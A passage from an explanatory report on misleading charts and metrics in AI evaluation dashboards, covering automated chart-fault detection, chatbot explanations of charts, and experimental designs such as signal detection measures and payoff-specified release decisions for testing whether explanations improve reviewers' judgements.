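| 50% | 71% | 74% |
| 10% | 21% | 24% |
| 5% | 11% | 13% |

If fewer than about a quarter of the charts were misleading, the share of GPT-4.1's flags that are correct would fall below the 44% break-even point. This comparison is rough because the break-even point comes from labels about unfair models, and a label about a chart's axis may have more or less influence. Newer models probably make fewer errors than these two. But if only one chart in 20 is misleading, even a detector that catches every misleading chart must flag fewer than about 7% of the accurate ones to keep more than 44% of its flags correct.

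A correct flag can also come with a wrong explanation. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right faults in 53.6% of the misleading charts, and o3 in 58.8%. When Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts, 14 came from misapplying a definition, such as calling a chart with several lines a chart with two vertical axes. Another ten came from misjudging the size of bars or slices, a skill needed to catch mistakes like the wrong bar heights on OpenAI's GPT-5 slide. Locating the faults was harder still. When the researchers asked another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to draw boxes around them, the area its boxes shared with people's boxes averaged only 13% of the total area the two covered.

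Some of these errors may be disagreements about what counts as a fault. The annotators who labelled part of the benchmark, all of whom had PhDs, agreed only moderately about which faults a chart had (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Dashboard owners have the true axis values, so they can instead use a linter, a program that checks a chart against fixed rules. Tonglet and colleagues also built one. On synthetic charts supplied with their true axis values, 99.7% of the linter's flags were correct, but it found only 52% of the misleading charts, largely because its rules covered six of the 12 faults. On real charts, where other software had to read the axes from the image, 63% of its flags were correct, and it found only 20% of the misleading charts.

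The 99.7% shows that the linter applies its rules reliably, not that every chart it flags would mislead somebody. The linter calls a vertical axis truncated whenever it starts above zero. It would therefore accept the temperature chart in *National Review*, whose very wide axis hid a century of warming, and flag a version that made the warming visible. The benchmark counts an excessively wide axis as a fault, but the linter has no rule for it.

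Neither approach would catch most misleading metrics. The benchmark leaves out charts that break no design rule and mislead only when paired with a particular claim. A bar chart of the face classifier's 90% accuracy, with its axis starting at zero, would pass every check but hide the much higher error rate for women with darker skin.

### Charts that mislead the software

A reviewer may just paste a chart into a chatbot and ask what it shows, instead of using a fault-finding tool. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, tested this situation on ten vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They drew accurate and misleading versions of 800 charts, with 100 pairs for each of eight kinds of distortion. The models answered an ordinary question about each chart, such as how two bars compared, on a seven-point scale, without any hint that the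 chart might be misleading.

The researchers concluded that a distortion had misled a model if the model's answers differed significantly between the two versions. Upside-down axes misled all ten models, stretched or squashed charts misled nine, and truncated axes misled seven, including all five commercial models. Three of the eight distortions affected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust of the commercial models. It noticed the upside-down axis in 79 of 100 charts.

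The test measures whether answers change, regardless of whether they are right, so a weak model that gave the same answer to every chart would appear perfectly robust. This may be why truncated axes seemed to affect some of the small models so little. The study dates from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to how often current models make these mistakes.

An automated explanation may repeat a reviewer's own misreading of a chart. A reviewer who thinks model B is far ahead because its bar is three times as tall may ask a chatbot and get a confident answer that agrees. That agreement would add no evidence, because both readings rely on the same distorted bars. Giving the chatbot the underlying scores instead of the chart removes the distortion, though it might still misinterpret the scores.

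### Correcting a misreading in conversation

The most detailed recent test of automated explanations is in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026), which studied accurate charts that people read too much into. The charts explain an AI system's prediction about one person, in this case an applicant for a higher credit card limit. An importance chart shows how much each factor, such as the number of loans, raised or lowered the applicant's current score. A what-if chart shows how the score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

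The importance chart compares the applicant with an average one, so a factor on which the applicant is average contributes little to the current score, even if its line in the what-if charts is steep. The factor with the steepest line may therefore not be the one that mattered most to the score. All nine people in a preliminary interview study still tried to rank the factors from the what-if charts.

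Adding more charts didn't reliably correct the interviewees. They next saw a dashboard with an importance chart, a what-if chart and a third kind, which together contained all the answers, but many kept using their favourite chart for everything. One inferred a ranking from the what-if chart, found that it agreed with the importance chart, and took this as proof that the method was sound. A chatbot that supplied the right chart for each question often failed too, because it didn't explain why the first chart couldn't answer the question. An evaluation dashboard that adds panels to prevent misreadings could have the same problem.

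Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows a chart that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI, each participant saw one of the two kinds of chart. The researchers randomly assigned each person a brief note on what the chart showed, a chatbot that only explained the chart's limits, or the full chatbot. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

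Everyone then answered ten questions, without the chatbot, about charts for two new applicants. The charts contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Support before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, importance chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, what-if chart |
|---|---|---|
| Brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
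| Chatbot explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot explains limits and shows another chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. If people had achieved them by over-correcting and answering "cannot tell" to everything, they would have done worse on the answerable questions. With the full chatbot, they did about 13 points better on those for both kinds of chart. The paper's overall scores are less reliable than these separate figures. For example, the separate scores for the importance chart with a brief note combine to about 44%, but the paper reports 49.3%.

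Even after using the full chatbot, people wrongly judged that the chart could answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The researchers checked 100 of the questions people had asked the full chatbot and found that it had chosen the right tool for 83. Participants asked about 12 questions each, so a typical person probably met about two poor choices. The study doesn't show whether these caused any of the remaining mistakes. Explaining the limits without offering an alternative also had a drawback, because people given this explanation rated the importance chart as less detailed than people who had only the brief note did.

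### Conversation compared with a fixed label

It is not yet clear whether the conversation itself helped. No group received a fixed text listing what the chart could not show, and the brief note described only what the chart did show. The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study. They were told to explore the chart's limits and given suitable questions to ask, some close to those in the test. A page with the same questions and written answers might have worked nearly as well.

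The test came immediately afterward and used the same kind of chart, so it shows transfer to new applicants but not to other kinds of display. It also involved individual credit decisions rather than AI test results. The error is still much like treating VERA's capability score of 0.800 as 80% of answers correct, because in both cases people read the display accurately but draw a conclusion it doesn't support.

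These results can't be compared directly with those for labels, because Gaba and colleagues measured choices and Xuan and colleagues measured comprehension. A label takes seconds to read and reaches everyone who looks at the chart. A chatbot can respond to a particular misunderstanding, but only if the reviewer asks something that reveals it. The participants had to ask questions, but a manager with ten minutes before a meeting might ask none.

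A person can also check a fixed label before users see it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Nobody deliberately gave the chatbot's users wrong explanations, so it's unknown whether they would follow one as readily as people followed the false label. They might be easier to mislead, since a fluent answer to their own question could be more convincing than a generic warning, or harder, since they can ask the chatbot to justify its answer.

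If many reviewers misread a metric in the same way, a dashboard owner could add a fixed note that uses the chatbot's method. The note under VERA's capability score might read: "0.800 means the model passed four of five benchmarks. It does not show how many answers were correct. Open this row to see the benchmark results." This explains the score's limit and points to better information, the combination that did best in the experiment. The note is also specific enough for someone to check, unlike a label that just calls a model unfair.

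## Measuring whether an explanation improved judgement

A dashboard owner who adds a note like the one under VERA's capability score has to test whether misleading displays mislead reviewers less and whether reviewers still believe the accurate ones. Reviewers may say the note helped, or become more suspicious of the whole dashboard, without judging any better.

### The basic experiment

The simplest design has four groups. Experimenters randomly assign each reviewer to a misleading or an accurate display of the same data, with or without the explanation. Let M and A be the average ratings of the misleading and accurate displays without the explanation, and M′ and A′ the averages with it. Then

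display effect without the explanation = M − A

display effect with the explanation = M′ − A′

explanation effect = (M − A) − (M′ − A′)

share of the display effect removed = explanation effect / (M − A)

In this invented example, reviewers rate model B's advantage over model A from 0 to 100.

| | Misleading display | Accurate display | Display effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 35 | 25 |
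| Explanation | 45 | 30 | 15 |

The explanation effect is 25 − 15, or 10 points, which is 40% of the original display effect. Ratings of the accurate display also fell by 5 points, which is over-correction.

The share makes it easier to compare experiments that used different scales, but it is less reliable than it looks. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval is about 2 to 18 points for the explanation effect and about 14% to 66% for the share. If the display effect had been only 5 points, its interval would include zero, so the share would be almost meaningless.

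Experimenters can use fewer participants by having each person rate both misleading and accurate displays. Nobody should see the same data in both versions, because the comparison would reveal the distortion. Each person has to be in only one explanation condition, since nobody can unlearn an explanation.

### Why the test needs controls, new displays and a delay

Wijnker and colleagues gave every group an explanation, so their results could partly reflect drift. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) observed such drift in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*. They had 353 Canadian psychology students rate social media posts, play a game, and rate the posts again. About half played a game that teaches people how misinformation works, and the rest played Tetris. The Tetris players also became slightly less willing to call posts true the second time (p = 0.045), although their game taught them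 nothing about misinformation.

Reviewers also need to judge displays that the explanation did not cover, or the test may measure only whether they remember the answer. Some of these displays should have the same fault, to test whether reviewers can apply the explanation. Others should have a different fault, to test how far the explanation transfers, or no fault, to test whether it makes reviewers see faults that aren't there.

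A delayed test matters because reviewers often read guidance long before they use it. Researchers seldom run one. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies of attempts to prepare people for misinformation, reports that 35 of them measured the result immediately. For a dashboard, the delay should match the usual time between reading the user guide and the review meeting.

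### When suspicion looks like skill

Researchers can also test an explanation by asking reviewers whether each display is misleading. Suppose that, before a warning, reviewers call 40% of the misleading displays and 10% of the accurate displays misleading. After the warning, the figures are 70% and 35%. An experimenter who showed only misleading displays would report that detection had risen by 30 points and would miss the 25-point rise in false alarms.

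Signal detection theory distinguishes how well a reviewer can spot misleading displays from how readily they call any display misleading. It assumes that every display arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that misleading displays arouse more on average. In the standard version, suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of display. The reviewer calls a display misleading when suspicion passes a threshold.

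Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A high c means that the reviewer needs a lot of suspicion before objecting. If H is the share of misleading displays that reviewers call misleading, and F is the share of accurate displays that they call misleading, then

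d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The arithmetic for the example is

before: d′ = −0.253 − (−1.282) = 1.03, and c = −(−0.253 − 1.282)/2 = 0.77

after: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.385) = 0.91, and c = −(0.524 − 0.385)/2 = −0.07

The reviewers' threshold dropped a lot, but their ability to tell the two kinds of display apart did not improve. With their original d′ and a false alarm rate of 35%, they would have caught 74% of the misleading displays instead of 70%. The fall in d′ is too small to prove that the warning did harm, because even with 200 judgements of each kind of display before and after, the 95% interval for the change would be about ±0.4.

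Simpler measures make the warning look more effective. The gap between H and F rises from 30 to 35 points, and if half the displays are misleading, the share of correct judgements rises from 65% to 67.5%. Both increase because the reviewers had been too reluctant to object, given that half the displays were misleading, and the warning happened to move their threshold for objecting to a better level.

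On a dashboard where one display in ten is misleading, the same shift would reduce the share of correct judgements from 85% to 65.5%, and the share of objections that were justified from 31% to 18%. With these figures, the warning increases the number of correct judgements only if more than about 45% of displays are misleading. A lower threshold can still be worthwhile if missing a misleading display is much worse than questioning an accurate one, but the dashboard owner should know that the warning did nothing more than lower it.

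### Average ratings have the same problem

Many experiments use rating scales instead of yes-or-no questions and compare the average ratings of true and false items. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that the result of this comparison also depends on how people use the scale, not just on their skill. As an example, Higham describes moving from Canada, where the average essay mark was about 70%, to Britain, where it was about 62%, and having to lower his marks although his opinion of the essays had not changed.

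In a model of how raters' use of a seven-point scale affects results, all raters were equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. Those who spread their answers over the whole scale rated true headlines an average of 1.00 point higher than false ones, while those who mostly answered 1 or 7 rated them 2.18 points higher. A researcher comparing these differences would wrongly conclude that the second group was twice as good.

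Higham and colleagues recommend AUC instead, here the chance that a true headline gets a higher rating than a false one. It uses only the order of the ratings, and it barely varied between their modelled raters. They applied it to an earlier experiment with about 1,200 players of Bad News, the game Graham and colleagues tested. AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after, which was not a significant change. The original researchers had concluded from average ratings that players got better at telling true headlines from false ones.

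Graham and colleagues found much the same in their own data. An earlier study of the game had included only three true posts and concentrated on the 18 false ones. The student teams used eight true posts and 24 false ones, and analysed both. Players' ratings of false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, replicating the earlier finding. But their ratings of true posts also fell, by 0.51, and AUC did not change.

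Researchers still disagree about whether such training improves discrimination in general. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and concluded that games and videos improve discrimination without making people more sceptical of everything. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people, reports the opposite for inoculation and media literacy training. Both used signal detection theory, so the choice between average ratings and d′ cannot explain the disagreement. One of the game's developers co-wrote the favourable analysis, which is a reason for some caution. None of these experiments involved dashboards, so anyone testing an explanation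 on a dashboard has to measure both discrimination and general scepticism.

The criticism also applies to the explanation effect defined above, because it is a difference between average ratings. Suppose an explanation only makes reviewers avoid high ratings. They still rate the accurate display of a 4-point gap at 35, but their rating of the misleading version drops from 60 to 50. The display effect shrinks from 25 to 15, so the explanation appears to have worked. An accurate display of a much larger gap would reveal the problem. If its rating drops from 75 to 59, reviewers have compressed the upper part of the scale, and the misleading chart still moves their ratings the same proportion of the way from the small gap's rating to the large gap's. Experimenters should therefore include accurate displays of both small and large differences.

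### The question can decide the result

Reviewers who look at the bars for 82% and 86% can answer several kinds of question, and an explanation may affect the answers differently.

| Outcome | Example question | How to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived size | How large is B's advantage, from 0 to 100? | Compare with ratings of an accurate display |
| Numerical estimate | How many more tasks did B solve? | The correct answer is 4 |
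| Choice of model | Would you replace A with B? | Needs probabilities and payoffs |
| Confidence | How likely is it that B is really better? | Compare with how often such answers are right |

Long and Kay show how much this choice can affect the results. They assigned each of 122 people one of four questions about truncated and full bar charts, to answer for 40 charts. When truncation reversed the order of the visible growth rates, people who compared percentage changes were 12.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly (95% interval 5.5 to 19.5). For people who compared the gaps between bars, the same kind of truncation changed their chance of answering correctly by only about 0.3 points (−1.9 to 2.4).

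People who estimated the gap in units were also hard to mislead. Just over half of their answers were exactly right, and the worst kind of truncation increased the average error by about 0.6 of a unit. But truncation had a large effect when Wijnker and colleagues asked people how big the difference seemed.

If researchers tested an explanation of truncated axes with the gap question, they would probably find no benefit, because there was almost no error to remove. They would learn little about whether it helps a reviewer who judges the bars by eye and never works out the gap. Long and Kay's participants also had four practice questions with the correct answers, which may have made them read the axis more carefully than a busy manager would.

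Quiz results about a display can also fail to predict how well people make decisions with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that judged how much fat was in a meal. One kind showed similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who predicted the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals more. People who judged the meal themselves, with the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. A dashboard team that chose between two explanations by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily pick the less useful one.

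### Confidence without accuracy

Researching a question online can make evaluators more confident in an AI's answer without making their judgements more accurate. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) hired 106 freelancers in Britain to judge answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants used a slider to show how likely each answer was to be right at the start, after seeing GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. One group also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

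The group with suggestions got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer without research. Yet their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even on the questions it got wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. This was weak evidence, because specialists judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong would lead a layperson towards the correct answer.

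Becoming more confident in a wrong answer isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 80%, and will sometimes do so when the answer is wrong. Someone who finds a contradiction should lower it to 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to

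0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33% = 66%

If people know how often research exposes a wrong answer, this average should never rise above its starting point. In the experiment it rose, which is good evidence that participants became too confident. The reason is less clear. Recchia and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But nobody had told participants how often 20 minutes of research by a layperson exposes an error, so they may have reasoned sensibly from too high an estimate.

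In a dashboard trial, experimenters could take many pairs of models that they have tested much more thoroughly than the dashboard shows, and ask reviewers how likely it is that one model in each pair is really better than the other. Well-calibrated reviewers are right about 80% of the time when they say 80%. An explanation that lowers reviewers' confidence has helped only if it lowers their confidence more in wrong conclusions than in right ones.

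### What people must know before a decision can be wrong

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, set a condition for calling people's decisions flawed. The participants must have had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. For this, an experiment has to specify

- the possible states of the world, one of which is true but unknown to the participant;
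- the prior probability of each state, before any evidence;
- the evidence, and how likely it is in each state;
- the actions the participant can choose;
- the payoff for each action in each state.

The best decision is the action with the highest expected payoff, given the evidence:

expected payoff of an action = sum over states of (probability of the state given the evidence × payoff of the action in that state)

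A good decision can turn out badly. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Only seven clearly used the same payoffs to reward participants and to evaluate them. If researchers pay a flat fee but score participants on accuracy, some participants may be trying to do something else, such as avoid the worst error.

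A study that fails this requirement can still use random assignment to show that an explanation changed people's choices, as it did with the labels that Gaba and colleagues tested. But without payoffs, nobody can say which of those choices were wrong.

### A release decision with a right answer

A release decision can meet this standard. In an invented task, a company uses model A, and a reviewer decides whether to replace it with a new model, B. The two possible states are that B will do better than A in real use or that it won't, and the evidence is B's lead on a test. All participants, whether or not they get the explanation, receive the record of 100 earlier candidates, 40 of which were better in use.

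| B's lead on the test | Better in use (40) | Not better (60) | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 points | 8 | 45 | 15% |
| 3 to 7 points | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 8 points or more | 20 | 3 | 87% |

The participants also learn the payoffs. Releasing B earns 10 points if it is better and costs 20 if it is not, and keeping A scores 0 either way. If q is the chance that B is better, releasing it is worthwhile when

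10 × q − 20 × (1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be greater than two thirds. The reviewer should therefore release B only when it leads by 8 points or more. For a 4-point lead, such as 86% against 82%, releasing B has an expected payoff of −5, so it is the wrong decision even if B turns out well.

Experimenters can plot the test scores on a truncated or a full axis, print the same values on both charts, and give half the participants an explanation. Without the printed values, one chart might contain more information than the other, and the best decision could then differ between them.

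| Strategy | Releases B when it leads by | Wrong releases per 100 candidates | Average score per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the evidence correctly | 8 points or more | 3 | 1.4 |
| Takes a middling lead for a large one | 3 points or more | 15 | 0.2 |
| Distrusts every chart | never | 0 | 0 |

Here "wrong" means that B was not better in use, and even the best strategy leads to three such releases. A warning that turned the second kind of reviewer into the third would prevent every bad release, and an experimenter who counted only bad releases would consider it a complete success. But the average score would fall from 0.2 to 0, because the reviewer would also reject every good model. A rational person without any test results would also score 0, so 0 is the right baseline for judging whether reviewers gained anything from the dashboard.

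If reviewers score below 1.4, the experimenters will want to know where the reviewers went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four places where people can lose points, apart from misunderstanding the task. Each suggests a question to ask and a different kind of explanation.

| Source of the loss | Question that could reveal it | Explanation that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Before any test, how many of 100 candidates are better? | State the base rate |
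| Misread display | How many points ahead is B? | Redraw the chart or explain the axis |
| Poor updating | Given this lead, how likely is B to be better? | Give the record as counts |
| Poor choice | Given that likelihood, would you release B? | Explain the payoffs |

A note about the axis can help only when reviewers have misread the display. The questions may change the behaviour they measure, since asking how many points B leads by makes people read the labels. It is safer to ask most of the questions after reviewers have decided, or to ask a separate group.

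Real reviewers rarely have such a record or agreed payoffs, and they bring their own goals, such as meeting a deadline or avoiding blame. The invented task can show whether an explanation helps people use the evidence they have, but not what they would do at work. To study that, experimenters could show reviewers the dashboard from a real pending decision, randomly include or leave out the explanation, and record the reviewers' recommendations. This would show whether the explanation changed the recommendations, but experimenters would have to wait for results from actual use to learn whether it improved them.

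## Whether explanations work equally well for different reviewers

Experiments on reviewers usually produce one average effect for an explanation, but an engineer, a compliance officer and a business manager may respond differently to the same note. To decide whom to help, an organisation needs to know which reviewers a display misleads more and which gain more from an explanation. These invented figures show how the two groups can differ.

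| | Display effect without the explanation | Display effect with it | Explanation effect | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 15 | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Managers | 25 | 15 | 10 | 40% |

Managers gain more points from the explanation than engineers do, but only because the chart misleads them more. The explanation removes the same share of the display effect in both groups. Even with the explanation, the chart misleads managers as much as it misled engineers without one.

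### PhD students in quantitative fields and in the humanities

Yang and colleagues compared PhD students in quantitative fields with PhD students in the humanities. Truncated bar graphs misled both groups. The quantitative students were slightly more resistant, but only when nobody had warned them about truncated axes.

The warning may help reviewers without statistical training most, but the same pattern could appear if it worked equally well for everyone. In the invented example, the explanation removes 40% of the effect for both engineers and managers, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6. A study of moderate size could easily detect the 10-point gap and miss the 6-point one. The quantitative students' advantage was slight to begin with, so chance could also explain why it disappeared.

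Whichever reading is correct, a data science team can't check a chart for a management meeting by asking whether it misleads anyone on the team, because the members may all get the same exaggerated impression. The comparison also covers a narrow range of education, since the humanities students were doctoral students too.

### Vocationally educated young adults

*Debunking misleading graphs effectively* studied vocational students and recent graduates in the Netherlands, aged 16 to 25, a group that researchers seldom reach. It was a follow-up by the Dutch team that had compared four correction formats in American adults. The team first interviewed ten students, who judged charts while thinking aloud, and then surveyed 130 others online.

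In the interviews, many students noticed that an axis did not start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. One, for example, read out that the axis ran from 250 to 550 in steps of 50. Only a few said that the bars made the difference look larger than it was. After seeing corrections, the students called almost all the truncated axes in new bar charts misleading, often with some triumph.

Many reviewers can already see that an axis starts at 80 without a dashboard note that reads "Axis starts at 80." The students lacked the next step, which is understanding how the axis affects the bars, so a better note might read "The bars exaggerate the gap, which is 4 points." The researchers didn't test these wordings.

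The interviews also fit rather poorly with the two-stage account of chart reading. Nearly all the students began with the title, the categories and the values, and many calculated the difference before they mentioned the bars. But reading numbers aloud is easier than describing a visual impression, and the students must at least have looked at the chart to find the numbers. The researchers suggest recording eye movements to settle the order in which students take in the bars and the numbers.

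The survey used 24 charts on subjects such as phone subscriptions and Netflix series. A third were bar charts, with a truncated axis in the misleading version. Another third compared two pictures, such as a cat and a dog. The accurate version scaled the pictures' areas to the data, while the misleading version scaled their heights, which exaggerates the difference because a picture drawn twice as high is also twice as wide and covers four times the area. The rest were pie charts, drawn in 3D in the misleading version. Participants rated 12 charts, half of them misleading, from "very small" to "very big", then rated corrected versions of the misleading ones, and then rated 12 new charts. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw corrections in the colourful style of the original, and the other half saw them in a plain style.

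| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Points |
|---|---|
| Display effect before the corrections | 8.4 |
| Fall in ratings when people saw a corrected chart | 10.0 |
| Display effect on new charts after the corrections | 6.0 |

The second figure seems to overstate the effect of the explanations. Ratings fell by more than the misleading designs had raised them. They also fell for the pie charts, whose 3D versions had not measurably misled people, and the fall did not differ significantly between the three types of chart. Something other than correcting a distortion must have lowered the pie chart ratings, and it probably lowered the others too. The researchers mention one possible cause, which is that people react less strongly to a surprising figure the second time they see it. In the interviews, students often judged how alarming or believable a figure was instead of how large the difference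 was.

The evidence that students learned to read new charts better is weak. The display effect fell by 2.4 points, from 8.4 to 6.0. The researchers found that the remaining 6.0-point effect was significant, which shows only that misleading charts still misled students, and they report no test of the fall itself. If individual ratings vary by about 20 points after allowing for the person and the subject, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about −0.4 to 5.2 points, which includes zero. The new charts also covered different subjects, and there was no comparison group that rated them without having seen corrections.

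Neither style of correction did significantly better. Students in the interviews had firm preferences, but some found the decorations distracting and others found the plain version boring. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. In the team's earlier study, the standard deviation of people's average correction effect was 21 points, so that difference would be about 10 points, as large as the whole fall in ratings. The researchers could have missed a smaller advantage for one style.

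### Comparing groups across studies

The vocational study can't show whether these students are easier to mislead than other people, because everyone in it had a vocational education. Surprisingly, misleading charts raised the Dutch students' ratings by only 8.4 points, compared with about 32 in the earlier American study. The Dutch figure is an average over three chart types, but even if the pie charts had no effect, the other two types would average only about 12.6.

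But the two studies used different charts. The American charts showed differences of 10 to 20%, while the Dutch bars differed by about 25% and the pictures by 50%. An accurate chart of a larger difference already gets a higher rating, which leaves less room for exaggeration. For a fair comparison, both groups would need to judge the same charts in the same experiment.

Differences in attention could also distort the comparison. The Dutch team excluded the answers it first collected in six classrooms, partly because many students seemed to click through the questions, with answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Someone who answers at random rates misleading and accurate charts the same on average, and so appears impossible to mislead. If a quarter of a group does this, a true display effect of 20 points would be measured as 15, and an explanation effect of 8 as 6. Researchers comparing busy managers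 with paid volunteers could therefore mistake the managers' haste for resistance to bad charts, and conclude from the smaller explanation effect that managers are hard to teach.

### What graph literacy predicts

If a short test could identify the reviewers whom charts mislead most, an organisation could give them more help. Researchers have tried this with tests of graph literacy, the ability to read values from a chart, compare them and extrapolate from them. Their results seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that graph literacy did not predict the size of the truncation effect, but Wijnker and colleagues found that it was a significant factor.

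Most of the conflict arises because the two teams predicted different things. Yang and colleagues predicted each person's truncation effect, which is the difference between their ratings of truncated and full charts. Wijnker and colleagues predicted the ratings themselves, and found that people with lower graph literacy gave higher ratings at every stage of the study. Suppose one person rates a full chart at 30 and a truncated one at 60, and another rates them at 45 and 75. The second person gives higher ratings, but truncation raises both people's ratings by 30 points.

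The same analysis found that women gave higher ratings than men at every stage. Both this difference and the one for graph literacy could come from how people use the rating scale, so neither shows that charts mislead one group more than another. Wijnker and colleagues had a measure, the misled score, that would have separated being misled from scale use, but they did not use it in this analysis. Their result therefore leaves open whether less literate readers are easier to mislead, and it does not contradict Yang and colleagues' finding.

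The vocational study, which did compare misleading with accurate charts, also found no significant effect of graph literacy. In the trial with the invented bird population, the estimated effect of truncation rose slightly with literacy, but not significantly.

| Study | What the researchers tried to predict | Result for graph literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Size of each person's truncation effect | Did not predict it |
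| Wijnker and colleagues | Ratings of charts | Lower literacy, higher ratings |
| *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* | Gap between misleading and accurate charts | No significant effect |

In the American study, people with lower graph literacy reduced their ratings more while a correction was on the screen, but their ratings had also started higher, which left more room for a reduction. At the other stages, including a week later, ratings had changed similarly at every level of literacy. If the extra gain is real, it lasted only while the correction was visible, which is one more reason to correct the chart on the dashboard itself.

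None of this proves that graph literacy is irrelevant. Both of the Dutch team's studies used a test with only four questions, so luck and inattention affect the scores. Measurements of how strongly truncation affects one person are noisy too, and noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the individual effects)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between people. If the true correlation is −0.3 and both measurements have a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of about −0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 350 people, compared with 85 if both measurements were perfectly reliable. The vocational study had literacy scores for 126 people.

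The timing of the test may also have made the results less clear. Participants in both studies took it after seeing the corrections, and two of the four American corrections were designed to activate the skills it measures. Some of the American participants may have seen the questions before in other online surveys, as Wijnker and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who want to use literacy as a predictor should measure it before showing participants an explanation.

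These tests may also measure the wrong skill. In *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy*, Varona, Bonilla and colleagues (2025) reviewed 374 papers and distinguished reading a chart from criticising it, which includes recognising misleading elements. They found that tests had concentrated on reading and that criticising had received less attention. The student who read out the axis from 250 to 550 would have earned a point for reading, but the bars could still have misled him. An organisation screening its reviewers would do better to show them a few misleading and accurate charts than to give them a general test.

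### When training teaches the misreading

Professionals know more about their field than participants in online studies do, but training can also cause people to misread results. In *The psychological reality of the learned “p < .05” boundary*, Rao, Bye and Varma studied how people compare p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

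Graduate students in psychology, unlike undergraduates, treated 0.05 as a boundary when they compared p-values. Rao and colleagues propose that people learn the boundary from statistics courses and from reading published research. The students were not randomly assigned to graduate school, so something else about them could explain the difference, but the proposal is plausible because the threshold is a convention that people have to learn.

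A boundary like this could easily affect a dashboard review. Suppose two candidate models lead the current one by 4.1 and 3.8 points, each with a standard error of 2, giving p-values of about 0.04 and 0.06. The evidence for the two models is nearly the same, but a dashboard that marks significant leads with a star would mark only the first. A manager who has never heard of p-values might ask what the star means, while a statistician may see no need to. A chart of both leads with their confidence intervals might help the statistician, but a note explaining what a p-value is would not.

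People who know a subject can also misread its metrics, as the machine learning students and the Harvard doctors showed with their answers to the base-rate problem. Five-year survival, the share of patients alive five years after a diagnosis, is another medical metric that is easy to misread. If a cancer kills every patient at 70 whatever the doctors do, finding it by screening at 63 instead of by symptoms at 67 raises five-year survival from 0% to 100% without anybody living longer.

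Experimenters could test whether professionals are misled by such a metric by randomly assigning them to see the same screening programme described by either survival after diagnosis or deaths in the whole population, then asking whether they would recommend it. The same design would suit staff who evaluate AI systems. One group could see the accuracy of the grader that flags harmful answers, another could see its precision at the expected base rate, and half of each group could also get an explanation. Running the trial with both engineers and compliance officers, and reporting their results separately, would show whether they need different explanations.

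### Testing the difference between groups

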